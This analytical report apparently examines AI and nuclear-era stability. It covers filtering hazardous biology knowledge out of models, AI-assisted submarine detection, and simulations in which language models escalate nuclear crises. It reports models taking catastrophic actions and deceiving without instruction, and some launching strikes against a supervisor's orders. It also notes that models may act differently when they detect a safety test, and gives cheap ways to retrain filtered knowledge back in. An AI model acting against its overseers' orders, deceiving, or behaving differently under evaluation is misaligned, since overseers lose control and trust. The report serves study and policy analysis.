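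Filtering also produces only one version of a model per training run. Roland and colleagues therefore added small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns and the general weights often stay frozen, so most of the knowledge collects in the module, which the developer can then delete. In an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, deletion worked about as well as filtering, and a single run gave sixteen possible combinations of subjects. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

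The modules also removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues withheld half the labels, the filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85 percent of the way through training, while the model with modules did as well as one 60 percent of the way through. Labels for real web text are likely to have gaps too.

### How the knowledge comes back

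O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The two methods failed under different conditions.

| Test | Filtered model | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Low score | Low score |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | Stays low | Recovers quickly |
| After fine-tuning on text about hazardous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Recovers more than ten times sooner |
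| With a passage containing the answer | High score | Low score |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | High score | High score |

The ten thousand steps covered only 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone with suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100. Their own experiments used models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences reversed this for about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

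Developers may be able to make relearning more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to predict such text badly. At 1 billion parameters, relearning took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. If that ratio carried over to *Deep Ignorance*, relearning would still cost only about $2,000.

Obtaining the text is probably harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This difficulty could well stop a small group, but it would be a much smaller obstacle to a government, which can hire specialists and may already have the documents.

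A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied at run time, such as through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the model could combine many passages or work out missing steps. The experiments mostly tested small models on recall and text prediction, so they provide little evidence about whether a strong reasoner could rebuild what the filter removed. O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve."

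### What a rival could confirm

Developers reveal little about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, said of filtering by these companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

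A rival that had the weights could check the developer's claim by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text and measuring how quickly the ability returned. This test is useful because a model can appear to lack knowledge it still has. Roland and colleagues tested an unlearning method, which tries to erase a subject after training, and it seemed to work until a small amount of fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. Slow relearning is therefore fairly good evidence that a particular file of weights lacks the knowledge.

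But the inspector would need a stock of hazardous text to run the test, and the result would apply only to the file tested. The owner might have another file with the knowledge intact. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method similar to the modules, in which one training run yields a version with the dual-use ability and a version without it. It presents being able to keep both versions for different users as an advantage. Russia could hardly have replaced its SS-18 missiles quickly or in secret, but the owner of a model can restore a deleted module by copying a file.

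### Why cyber skill is harder to remove

Biology suits filtering because the hazardous part seems to be small and mostly made up of specific facts. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, each sensitive subject made up about 0.25 percent of the text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, where other researchers have had poor results.

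The ability to find software flaws is harder to isolate than biological knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview acquired it along with general coding ability, and filtering out all the training data that teaches a model to spot errors would also remove much of what teaches it to write sound code.

Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects that Roland and colleagues removed, but their cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and the general training collection still included ordinary code in every language except Lisp. They showed that a model can lack knowledge of the security literature, but did not test whether it could still break into a computer. Leaving out published exploits and attack manuals might slow a model down, but a good programmer could rediscover many of the techniques. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when an unwanted capability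 overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

### A laboratory trial

Even where developers can remove knowledge from a model, the effect depends on how much that knowledge was helping anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

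| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The two groups differed by only one person on the core tasks, and neither difference in the table is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they pooled the results from all the tasks afterwards and estimated that a novice with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The group with language models also tended to get further through the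 procedures, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial tested mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since surpassed, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate. It is better evidence of how poorly benchmark scores reflect the practical help a model gives. Leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they gave novices at most a modest advantage in the lab. A filter that cuts a model's WMDP-Bio score to chance may therefore do much less to reduce what a novice can make. The effect could be larger for a trained biologist, who knows what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. A negotiator cannot tell from a benchmark score which of these people will use the model.

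### What a limit on biological knowledge could do

On this evidence, the best candidates for removal are narrow bodies of fact, such as parts of virology and perhaps nuclear weapons physics. Exploit-writing looks like a poor candidate, and long-term planning looks worse, since a model could learn it from almost any text about people pursuing goals. So the claim that general-purpose capabilities cannot be separated is too strong, though it holds best for the broad skills that armed forces would find most useful.

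A model's biological knowledge is also a weak basis for judging its effect on stability between nuclear powers, because helping novices gives neither government a reason to strike first. A government that wanted biological weapons could use its own scientists or fine-tune a filtered model on its own files, so filtering the model would do little to reassure its rival.

Rivals could more plausibly agree to filter biological knowledge out of the models whose weights their companies publish. Anyone can download such a model and test how quickly it relearns that knowledge, so neither side would have to open its laboratories to inspectors. Both sides have reason to keep the knowledge from terrorists, and the agreement would work even if each government privately kept an unfiltered version. The agreement would resemble a joint export control more than START II, because neither side would give up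 anything it could use against the other.

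## AI-assisted submarine detection and the forces it threatens

AI that could find missile submarines would directly threaten nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general John Shanahan (2025) calls the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing." A state that doubts its submarines would survive an attack has more reason to fire first, and so does its rival, which may hope to escape retaliation.

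The United States has fourteen missile submarines, by the Hoover Institution's count, and keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

To threaten such a fleet, a navy must search large areas of ocean, recognize a submarine among other sounds, and track it until the attack. Machine learning could help with each task by predicting where a search is most likely to succeed, picking faint machinery noise out of recordings, combining reports from different sensors (fusion), and linking scattered reports into a track. Defence Connect's *AI-powered submarine hunter demonstrates the future of allied undersea warfare* reports that the US Navy and Lockheed Martin demonstrated submarine-hunting software that they can retrain quickly at the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026, though this account relies on the manufacturer.

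China plans a sensor network called Transparent Ocean. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes its five layers: seabed sensors joined by cables, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain." In February 2026, Horowitz judged that the system was still in research and prototyping.

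### Why submarines are hard to find

Background noise is a large part of what makes submarines hard to detect. A sonar program has to classify sounds as either a submarine or just the sea. Suppose it makes a million such classifications an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000. It will raise 240 false alarms a day in a search for perhaps five submarines. Making the program less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss quiet submarines. Better algorithms can improve this trade-off but not remove it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that tracking software can lose its targets when false alarms are too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

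Even a perfect detector would take a long time to search an ocean. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines, the kind that hunt ships and other submarines, looking for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea near their home coasts. Each missile submarine stays in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, which the Americans already know, and two hunters search each area. A hunter travels at 10 km an hour and detects everything within 10 km on either side, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. If the missile submarine stayed still, two hunters would be certain to find it within 63 days. But a moving submarine can slip into water that they have already searched, so the chance of having found it after *t* days is roughly

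*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/63).

This reaches 95 percent only after about six months. The assumptions also favour the hunters, who face no interference and whose sonar never raises a false alarm. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres. A rival with ten equally good hunters would need about five years to reach 95 percent over 30 million square kilometres.

The hunters must also track each submarine they find until they have found the rest. Underwater drones could do this more cheaply than crewed submarines, but they run out of energy, so another drone would have to be near enough to take over wherever the submarine went. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal to each other over 10 km, which he considers generous. At that spacing, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones. The drones would also have to operate without supervision,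 and the French research institute Ifri (2026) describes the move from automated to autonomous underwater drones as "still in its infancy."

The side with missile submarines can use the same technology to protect them. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions," seas near home that their ships, aircraft and sensors can defend. If an intruder searching a bastion meets the defenders' sensors three times as often as it meets missile submarines, the chance that the defenders detect it first is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. More sensors raise that chance, and sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than off a rival's coast. Stefanick therefore expects new undersea technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks the submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

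Other recent assessments mostly agree. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, looked at quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection. He calls this progress "evolutionary rather than revolutionary." Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is difficult, though he does not rule out a breakthrough.

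A gloomier Australian report, ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), judged the oceans "likely" or "very likely" to become transparent by the 2050s, even if submarines become stealthier, according to a summary in Subsim's *Will all submarines, even nuclear ones, be obsolete and 'visible' by 2040?*. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* takes its figure from a Chinese defence-industry study. Militarnyi's *Submarine Survival Could Drop to 5%* treats that result as unconfirmed and mentions analysts who think such publications have aims beyond the technical. The sceptics have the better case for the next decade or two, mainly because they explain what a navy would have to do after it first detects a submarine.

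### The same detector against one boat and against eight

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation from the sea has to find every boat. If each boat is found independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. In the first row of the table, *p* is 90 percent.

| Boats at sea | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding all, if each find is independent | 90% | 66% | 43% |
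| Chance of finding all, with a 50% chance of a shared weakness | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| Chance of finding all, if the attacker finds every boat or none | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The same detector is therefore a much greater threat to a state with one boat at sea than to a state with eight. Against eight, an attacker would still face retaliation more often than not. To be 90 percent sure of finding all eight, the attacker would need a nearly 99 percent chance of finding each one. If the state with one boat at sea sends out three more in a crisis, the attacker's chance of finding them all with the same detector falls from 90 to 66 percent, though the sudden departures might alarm the attacker.

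But the detections may not be independent. The boats may all leave from the same port or pass through the same strait. China's may have to use the Miyako Strait, about 250 km wide, to reach the open Pacific from its northern bastions. Boats of the same design may also make the same identifiable noise. In the second row, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of discovering a shared weakness that reveals every boat. Otherwise it finds each one with probability 0.8. The average for any one boat is still 90 percent, but having eight boats protects the fleet less than it would if detections were independent. In the third row, having more boats gives no protection.

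During the Cold War, American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones and could follow them from port, which avoided a long random search. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said that his side could "do a body count" of the Soviet missile submarines and knew where they were. If he was right, better engineering and skilled crews brought the United States close to the capability that strategists now fear from AI. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

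Dependence can also help the fleet, because a submarine following one boat cannot search for another, and sinking one boat would warn the rest. In that case, even 43 percent could be too high.

### Faster science as the capability

None of the detection software described so far needs a general-purpose model. Such a model might matter more by speeding up the research behind new sensors. Pruet and colleagues imagine a scenario in which AI speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Sensing technology in this scenario would, before the last of them first deploys, already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

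Pruet and colleagues offer AI-assisted submarine detection as an illustration rather than a forecast, but they argue that it is not pure speculation. Researchers have long tried to use AI to separate a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise. Generative AI also shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical in the field. No one had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote.

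Scientists disagree about how much AI will speed up research. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that it could even slow science down, if better predictions from flawed theories persuade researchers to keep those theories. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but admit that very few measurements exist.

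If AI made research ten times faster, the sceptics' forecasts would be weaker, because the twenty years of ordinary progress over which Stefanick expects submarines to stay safe would take two. Faster research could supply the better batteries and smaller electronics that a large sensor network would need. It could also produce quieter submarines and better decoys, but once a submarine is quiet enough compared with the sea around it, further quieting barely reduces the range at which sonar can detect it. So even if AI accelerated research on hiding and finding submarines equally, the balance between them could still shift. The sea would still be noisy, though, and engineers would still have to test their sensors in it.

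It is hard to see what a treaty could limit here, because the capability in the scenario is faster science through AI that proposes materials, designs experiments and interprets data. Oceanographers, battery makers and designers of quieter submarines would all want it too. Just Security describes an American ocean-observing network as important to food security and climate research as well as to military readiness. American policy also groups hiding submarines with hunting them, since a national science strategy quoted in State of Connecticut's *White House Tech Strategy Lists Navy Submarines As Top Priority* puts submarine survivability and anti-submarine warfare in a single priority.

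A limit on AI-driven science would therefore restrict much harmless research, along with work that protects submarines. A navy could still train a narrow sonar program on its own recordings, and according to Sanchez, AI processing of sonar is the only method that currently improves detection.

### How a threatened state might respond

Better detection is most dangerous if it leads the threatened state to adopt hasty launch procedures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also by Horowitz, uses the launch-warning software discussed earlier to illustrate a general theory that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate, the more risks it will take with AI in its nuclear forces to gain speed.

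Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia seems to feel weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear weapons. It has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear systems such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz suggests North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted by automation for similar reasons.

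The theory also covers how trust in a technology changes over time:

- Early on, people expect too much of it and stop checking its errors, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted a false identification and fired on friendly forces.
- After disappointments, people may trust the technology less than it deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature. In a nuclear force, such distrust could mean ignoring a good program that would have exposed a false warning.
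- With experience, expectations come to match what the technology can do.

Horowitz considers the early stage the most dangerous for stability. Officers may trust a warning system too much, or leaders may take chances in a crisis because they think AI lets them see more than it does. Together with the argument about confidence, this suggests the worst case is an insecure state that adopts AI while expectations are still too high. He also thinks armed forces have good reasons to be cautious, since they want weapons that work and that they can control. Training can reduce automation bias even at an early stage.

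Horowitz's examples do not isolate the effect of confidence. Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and he expects autocrats to favor automation for another reason, which is that they distrust their own soldiers. China fits the theory less well. Its missile submarines are easier to detect than American ones, yet in 2024 it agreed with the United States that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. A non-binding statement is easy to make, so this is only weak evidence against him.

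Horowitz's theory works less well when AI itself erodes a state's confidence that it can retaliate, because Horowitz mostly treats that confidence as independent of AI. Suppose a state relies on four missile submarines at sea and keeps AI out of its launch procedures. Its rival then builds a network that finds each boat independently with probability 0.9, giving it a 66 percent chance of finding all four. The state had good reason to be cautious about AI and now has a reason to automate its launch procedures, although its own AI has not changed. If it does automate them, its rival has more to fear from a false alarm and may prepare to strike sooner. Horowitz's prediction can still be right at each step, but we can no longer use the state's initial confidence to predict where the process will end.

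The network might be destabilizing even if it didn't work. If the threatened government believed a claim like the Chinese 5 percent figure, it could lose confidence in submarines that were still safe. The network's owner could also trust the system when it had missed a submarine.

Instead of automating its launches, a state that loses confidence in its submarines could build more of them or defend its bastions better. An opinion article from Armed Forces Press (2025) suggests that the United States could add mobile land-based missiles and missile defences. These measures could start or worsen an arms race, but most would reduce the pressure to fire quickly in a crisis. They also take years, while a government can change its launch orders in days. States should have enough time if detection improves as gradually as Sanchez expects, but they might not under the tenfold scenario. Pruet and colleagues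 likewise argue that a state is less likely to act pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond. How fast detection improves could therefore matter as much as how good it eventually becomes.

### What posture adds, and what capability still tells a rival

The effect of a sensor also depends on where a navy puts it. A listening device off the navy's own coast can protect its missile submarines from hunters, while the same device outside a rival's port can help the navy follow the rival's missile submarines out to sea.

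Transparent Ocean could make a conventional war more likely while reducing the pressure to use nuclear weapons first, so calling submarine detection "destabilizing" would describe only part of its effect. Horowitz warns that if it exposed American attack submarines near Taiwan, the United States would find it harder to deter a Chinese attack on the island. But those submarines are also the greatest threat to China's missile submarines, so exposing them could make China more confident that it could retaliate.

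Judging posture also suggests limits that do not require banning a technology. American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines could also threaten China's missile submarines in the same waters. The political scientist David Logan, whom Stefanick quotes, suggests that the United States might limit operations against the missile submarines, even if this somewhat weakened its conventional advantages. China would still have to believe that the limit would hold in a war.

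If a navy could locate every submarine in every ocean at once and keep tracking them all, sending out more boats or moving them elsewhere would hardly help. A state that relied only on submarines would be exposed even to a rival with peaceful intentions. For a particular fleet, then, it is worth estimating the chance that a rival could find all its boats at once and how long it could track them. The rival's sensor network gives some basis for the estimate, since other states may be able to observe its cables, buoys and drones. But a software update could make an existing network much better at finding submarines without any change that outsiders can see.

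## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Better submarine detection could weaken a state's ability to retaliate, while a language model that advises leaders in a crisis could change what they decide to do with their forces. A negotiator might list this capability as "strategic reasoning" or "decision support", and would want to know whether it makes leaders more likely to escalate. Researchers have studied this question by putting models in charge of fictional countries in simulations.

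*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five models. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated the most. In RLHF, people score a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they prefer.

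In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| A short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
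| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 28% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to almost 0 | 48% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The original instructions were about 1,800 words long, and each addition was about 50. The instruction about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had already been rare. Elbaum and Panter go too far in concluding that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because the instruction helps only if users include it, and a commander who wanted bolder advice could presumably write one with the opposite effect. But their result does show that a few lines of text can make the same model look much more or less dangerous.

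In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models in 14,400 simulations. Each model acted as an autonomous agent with a menu of actions, some of them catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. The models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to. Fujimoto and Benz point out that stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk, and that some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A human who can refuse permission is therefore not fully in control if the software can still carry out the action.

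### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

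| Highest level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

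The game also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although it had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini reached all-out war once, by choosing it.

Nine games had no explicit deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2 played very differently in the two groups.

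| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation (out of 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude's median peak escalation | About 850 | About 850 |

In one game about a regime's survival, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On the last turn before the deadline, it ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out.

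Payne suspects that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, but he admits that outsiders cannot prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. A simpler explanation is that the deadline changed the best move. If a losing player has a 30 percent chance of recovering by waiting and a 20 percent chance of winning by a nuclear attack, it should wait. When the game is about to end, waiting offers no chance of recovery, but attacking still offers a 20 percent chance of winning. A player whose only goal is to win will then switch from restraint to attack, even though its goal has not changed. This resembles Jervis's point that a state has more reason to strike when it expects little from continued peace.

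The games do not isolate the effect of deadlines, because Payne built them into particular scenarios. Those scenarios also involved fears of a first strike or the fall of a regime, which could encourage escalation by themselves. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

Some of his games used the same scenario, so they give better evidence that the players matter. In a crisis over an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude and Gemini played the same crisis, the game reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.2 against itself would have found it very restrained.

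### 380,000 answers to questions about real states

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest of these studies. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and gave them to eight models, varying the state that each model advised and some of the wording. Each model answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis, and the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

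| What varied in the crisis scenarios | Share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or attack |
|---|---|
| The model | From 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) |
| The state advised, averaged over all models | From 10% (United States) to 31% (North Korea) |
| Added sentences about a threat to national survival and a strategic strike | A change of −1 to +8 percentage points, depending on the model |

The models' answers also varied by chance. When a model answered the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this most often, in 42 percent of its cases. Much of its apparent aggressiveness was inconsistency, since 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

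Some models escalated more than others under nearly all conditions. GLM chose nuclear options most often for eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, and DeepSeek did so for the ninth, Israel. These results are evidence about the models themselves, and a government choosing an adviser would have good reason to avoid GLM. The developer's nationality would be a poor substitute for testing, because ERNIE, the most restrained model overall, is Chinese, as are GLM and DeepSeek.

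These rankings did not carry over to other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements 69 percent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, nearly every answer was no, regardless of the model or the state it advised. So a tendency can be stable across models and states, at least on a question where the options are so lopsided.

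The differences between states are harder to interpret. Some may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller follow-up test a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But in an earlier study by Jensen's group, which Elbaum and Panter summarize, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to say which states these models favour. The language can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

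GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's games and in this benchmark, where every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about crises. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figures count games rather than individual answers. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn has about a 35 percent chance of doing so at least once in 22 turns, the average length of Payne's games without deadlines. GPT-5.2 did so in only 17 percent of those games. His deadline games averaged 11 turns, so the same player would use nuclear weapons in about 20 percent of them, but GPT-5.2 did so in all of them. Counting games therefore cannot explain its behaviour under deadlines, and the rules and stories of those games must account for much of the rest of the gap.

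### Three jobs for the same model

All these experiments record what a model recommends or does. Its effect on a real crisis would also depend on how much authority a government gives the model's output, which is a matter of posture.

The first case is an AI adviser that drafts options for leaders to weigh. It could give them more time to think by doing hours of staff work in minutes. Staff could also ask it the same question several times. If some answers included using nuclear weapons and others did not, staff would know not to rely on any of them. They would miss this inconsistency if they asked only once.

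Even a human who makes the final choice can depend on the model for the list of options. A model that behaved like those in Payne's games might never propose a concession. Jensen and colleagues noticed a related problem when they let models reject the listed options. On arms control, models rejected them in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list.

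A model could also check early-warning data for errors. Suppose leaders must decide whether to launch within ten minutes of a warning. If officers need six minutes to check the sensors, leaders have four minutes to decide. If a model does the check in one minute, they have nine. But a government that fears losing its command posts might use the faster check to shorten the deadline from ten minutes to three. Its leaders would then have only two minutes to decide, even though the model works equally well in both cases.

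Even an accurate check of this kind could confirm mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, and the model judges 95 percent of each correctly. It would dismiss 950 false alarms, which is very useful, but it would confirm the other 50, so about 98 percent of the warnings it confirmed would be false. Officers would be safer than before if they treated its confirmation as one more reason to investigate, but in more danger if they treated it as proof, because the remaining false alarms would now look more credible.

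The riskiest arrangement is a system whose recommendations people follow because they have no time to question them. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat or attack in 10 percent of crises. Leaders with time to weigh the advice might accept 5 percent of those recommendations, and so act on them in 0.5 percent of crises, while leaders under pressure might accept 80 percent and act on them in 8 percent of crises. That is a sixteenfold difference, compared with a roughly threefold difference between GLM and ERNIE. These acceptance rates are invented, and Jensen and colleagues leave the study of how people use such advice to future work, but the example shows why a model's escalation rate is a poor guide to the danger unless we know who acts on its advice.

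A government might not know which of these arrangements it has. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and conventional forces could shape nuclear decisions without leaders realizing it. He thinks officials should have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to connect command networks across the armed forces and use AI to help interpret incoming information. One of the plan's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same effort. An AI system that advises on conventional operations could therefore influence a nuclear decision even if no one assigned it that role.

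In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) doubts that the stabilizing roles will work in practice. They depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. States also mean different things by deterrence. Russia's version is more coercive than the West's and puts more weight on early escalation, so software built around one country's assumptions could misread the other's signals. Records of past close calls are often secret, which leaves gaps in the data any system could learn from.

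Her argument is convincing for tools that interpret a rival's intentions. It is weaker for a tool that checks a state's own sensors for faults, which requires neither agreement with the rival nor a theory of deterrence. Both sides benefit if such a tool prevents a launch on a false alarm. The gaps in the data would still be a problem, because real attacks and serious false alarms are both rare.

### How far to trust a simulated crisis

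Payne's game gives players a reason to escalate. The side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but the rules give players no reason to fear losing their cities. The instructions also told one side that its leader was unpredictable and willing to take risks, so some of Gemini's statements about the value of unpredictability may come from playing that role. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style. That answers the concern about the leader's character, but the scoring rule may still have contributed to the high overall rate of nuclear use.

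A model may also detect that it is in a game. Payne's two powers closely resemble the Cold War superpowers, and the models' training data includes many texts about nuclear strategy. A model that treats the crisis as a strategy exercise might choose a clever move it would not recommend to an actual president. It might also behave more cautiously than in real use if it inferred that it was in a safety test.

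Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players, who would help to show how much of the escalation comes from the rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) criticizes work like Payne's for relying on synthetic settings instead of real training simulations with human participants. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This makes it less likely that the rules explain all of the escalation, but the models were older and the simulation had no nuclear options.

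No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he expects AI to enter neighbouring systems. The experiments are therefore more relevant to AI that advises leaders than to AI that can order a launch.

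The absolute rates in these studies are poor forecasts of what would happen in a real crisis. Differences within a study are more informative because the rules stay the same. Elbaum and Panter used the same game and scoring with and without the instruction about de-escalation, so an incentive to be dramatic cannot by itself explain why escalation fell by 57 percent. Jensen and colleagues likewise changed only the name of a state in their questions. These differences might shrink, grow or reverse with a newer model or when real staff use the model, but they make a single stability label for "decision support" look unreliable.

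A rival would struggle to observe the conditions that matter most. It might learn which company supplies a government's model, and it could run its own crisis scenarios on the public version. But it probably would not see the instructions officers give the model, and it could not easily tell whether they treat its answers as suggestions or orders. A government could also change the instructions, or how officers treat the answers, in the middle of a crisis without changing the model's weights.

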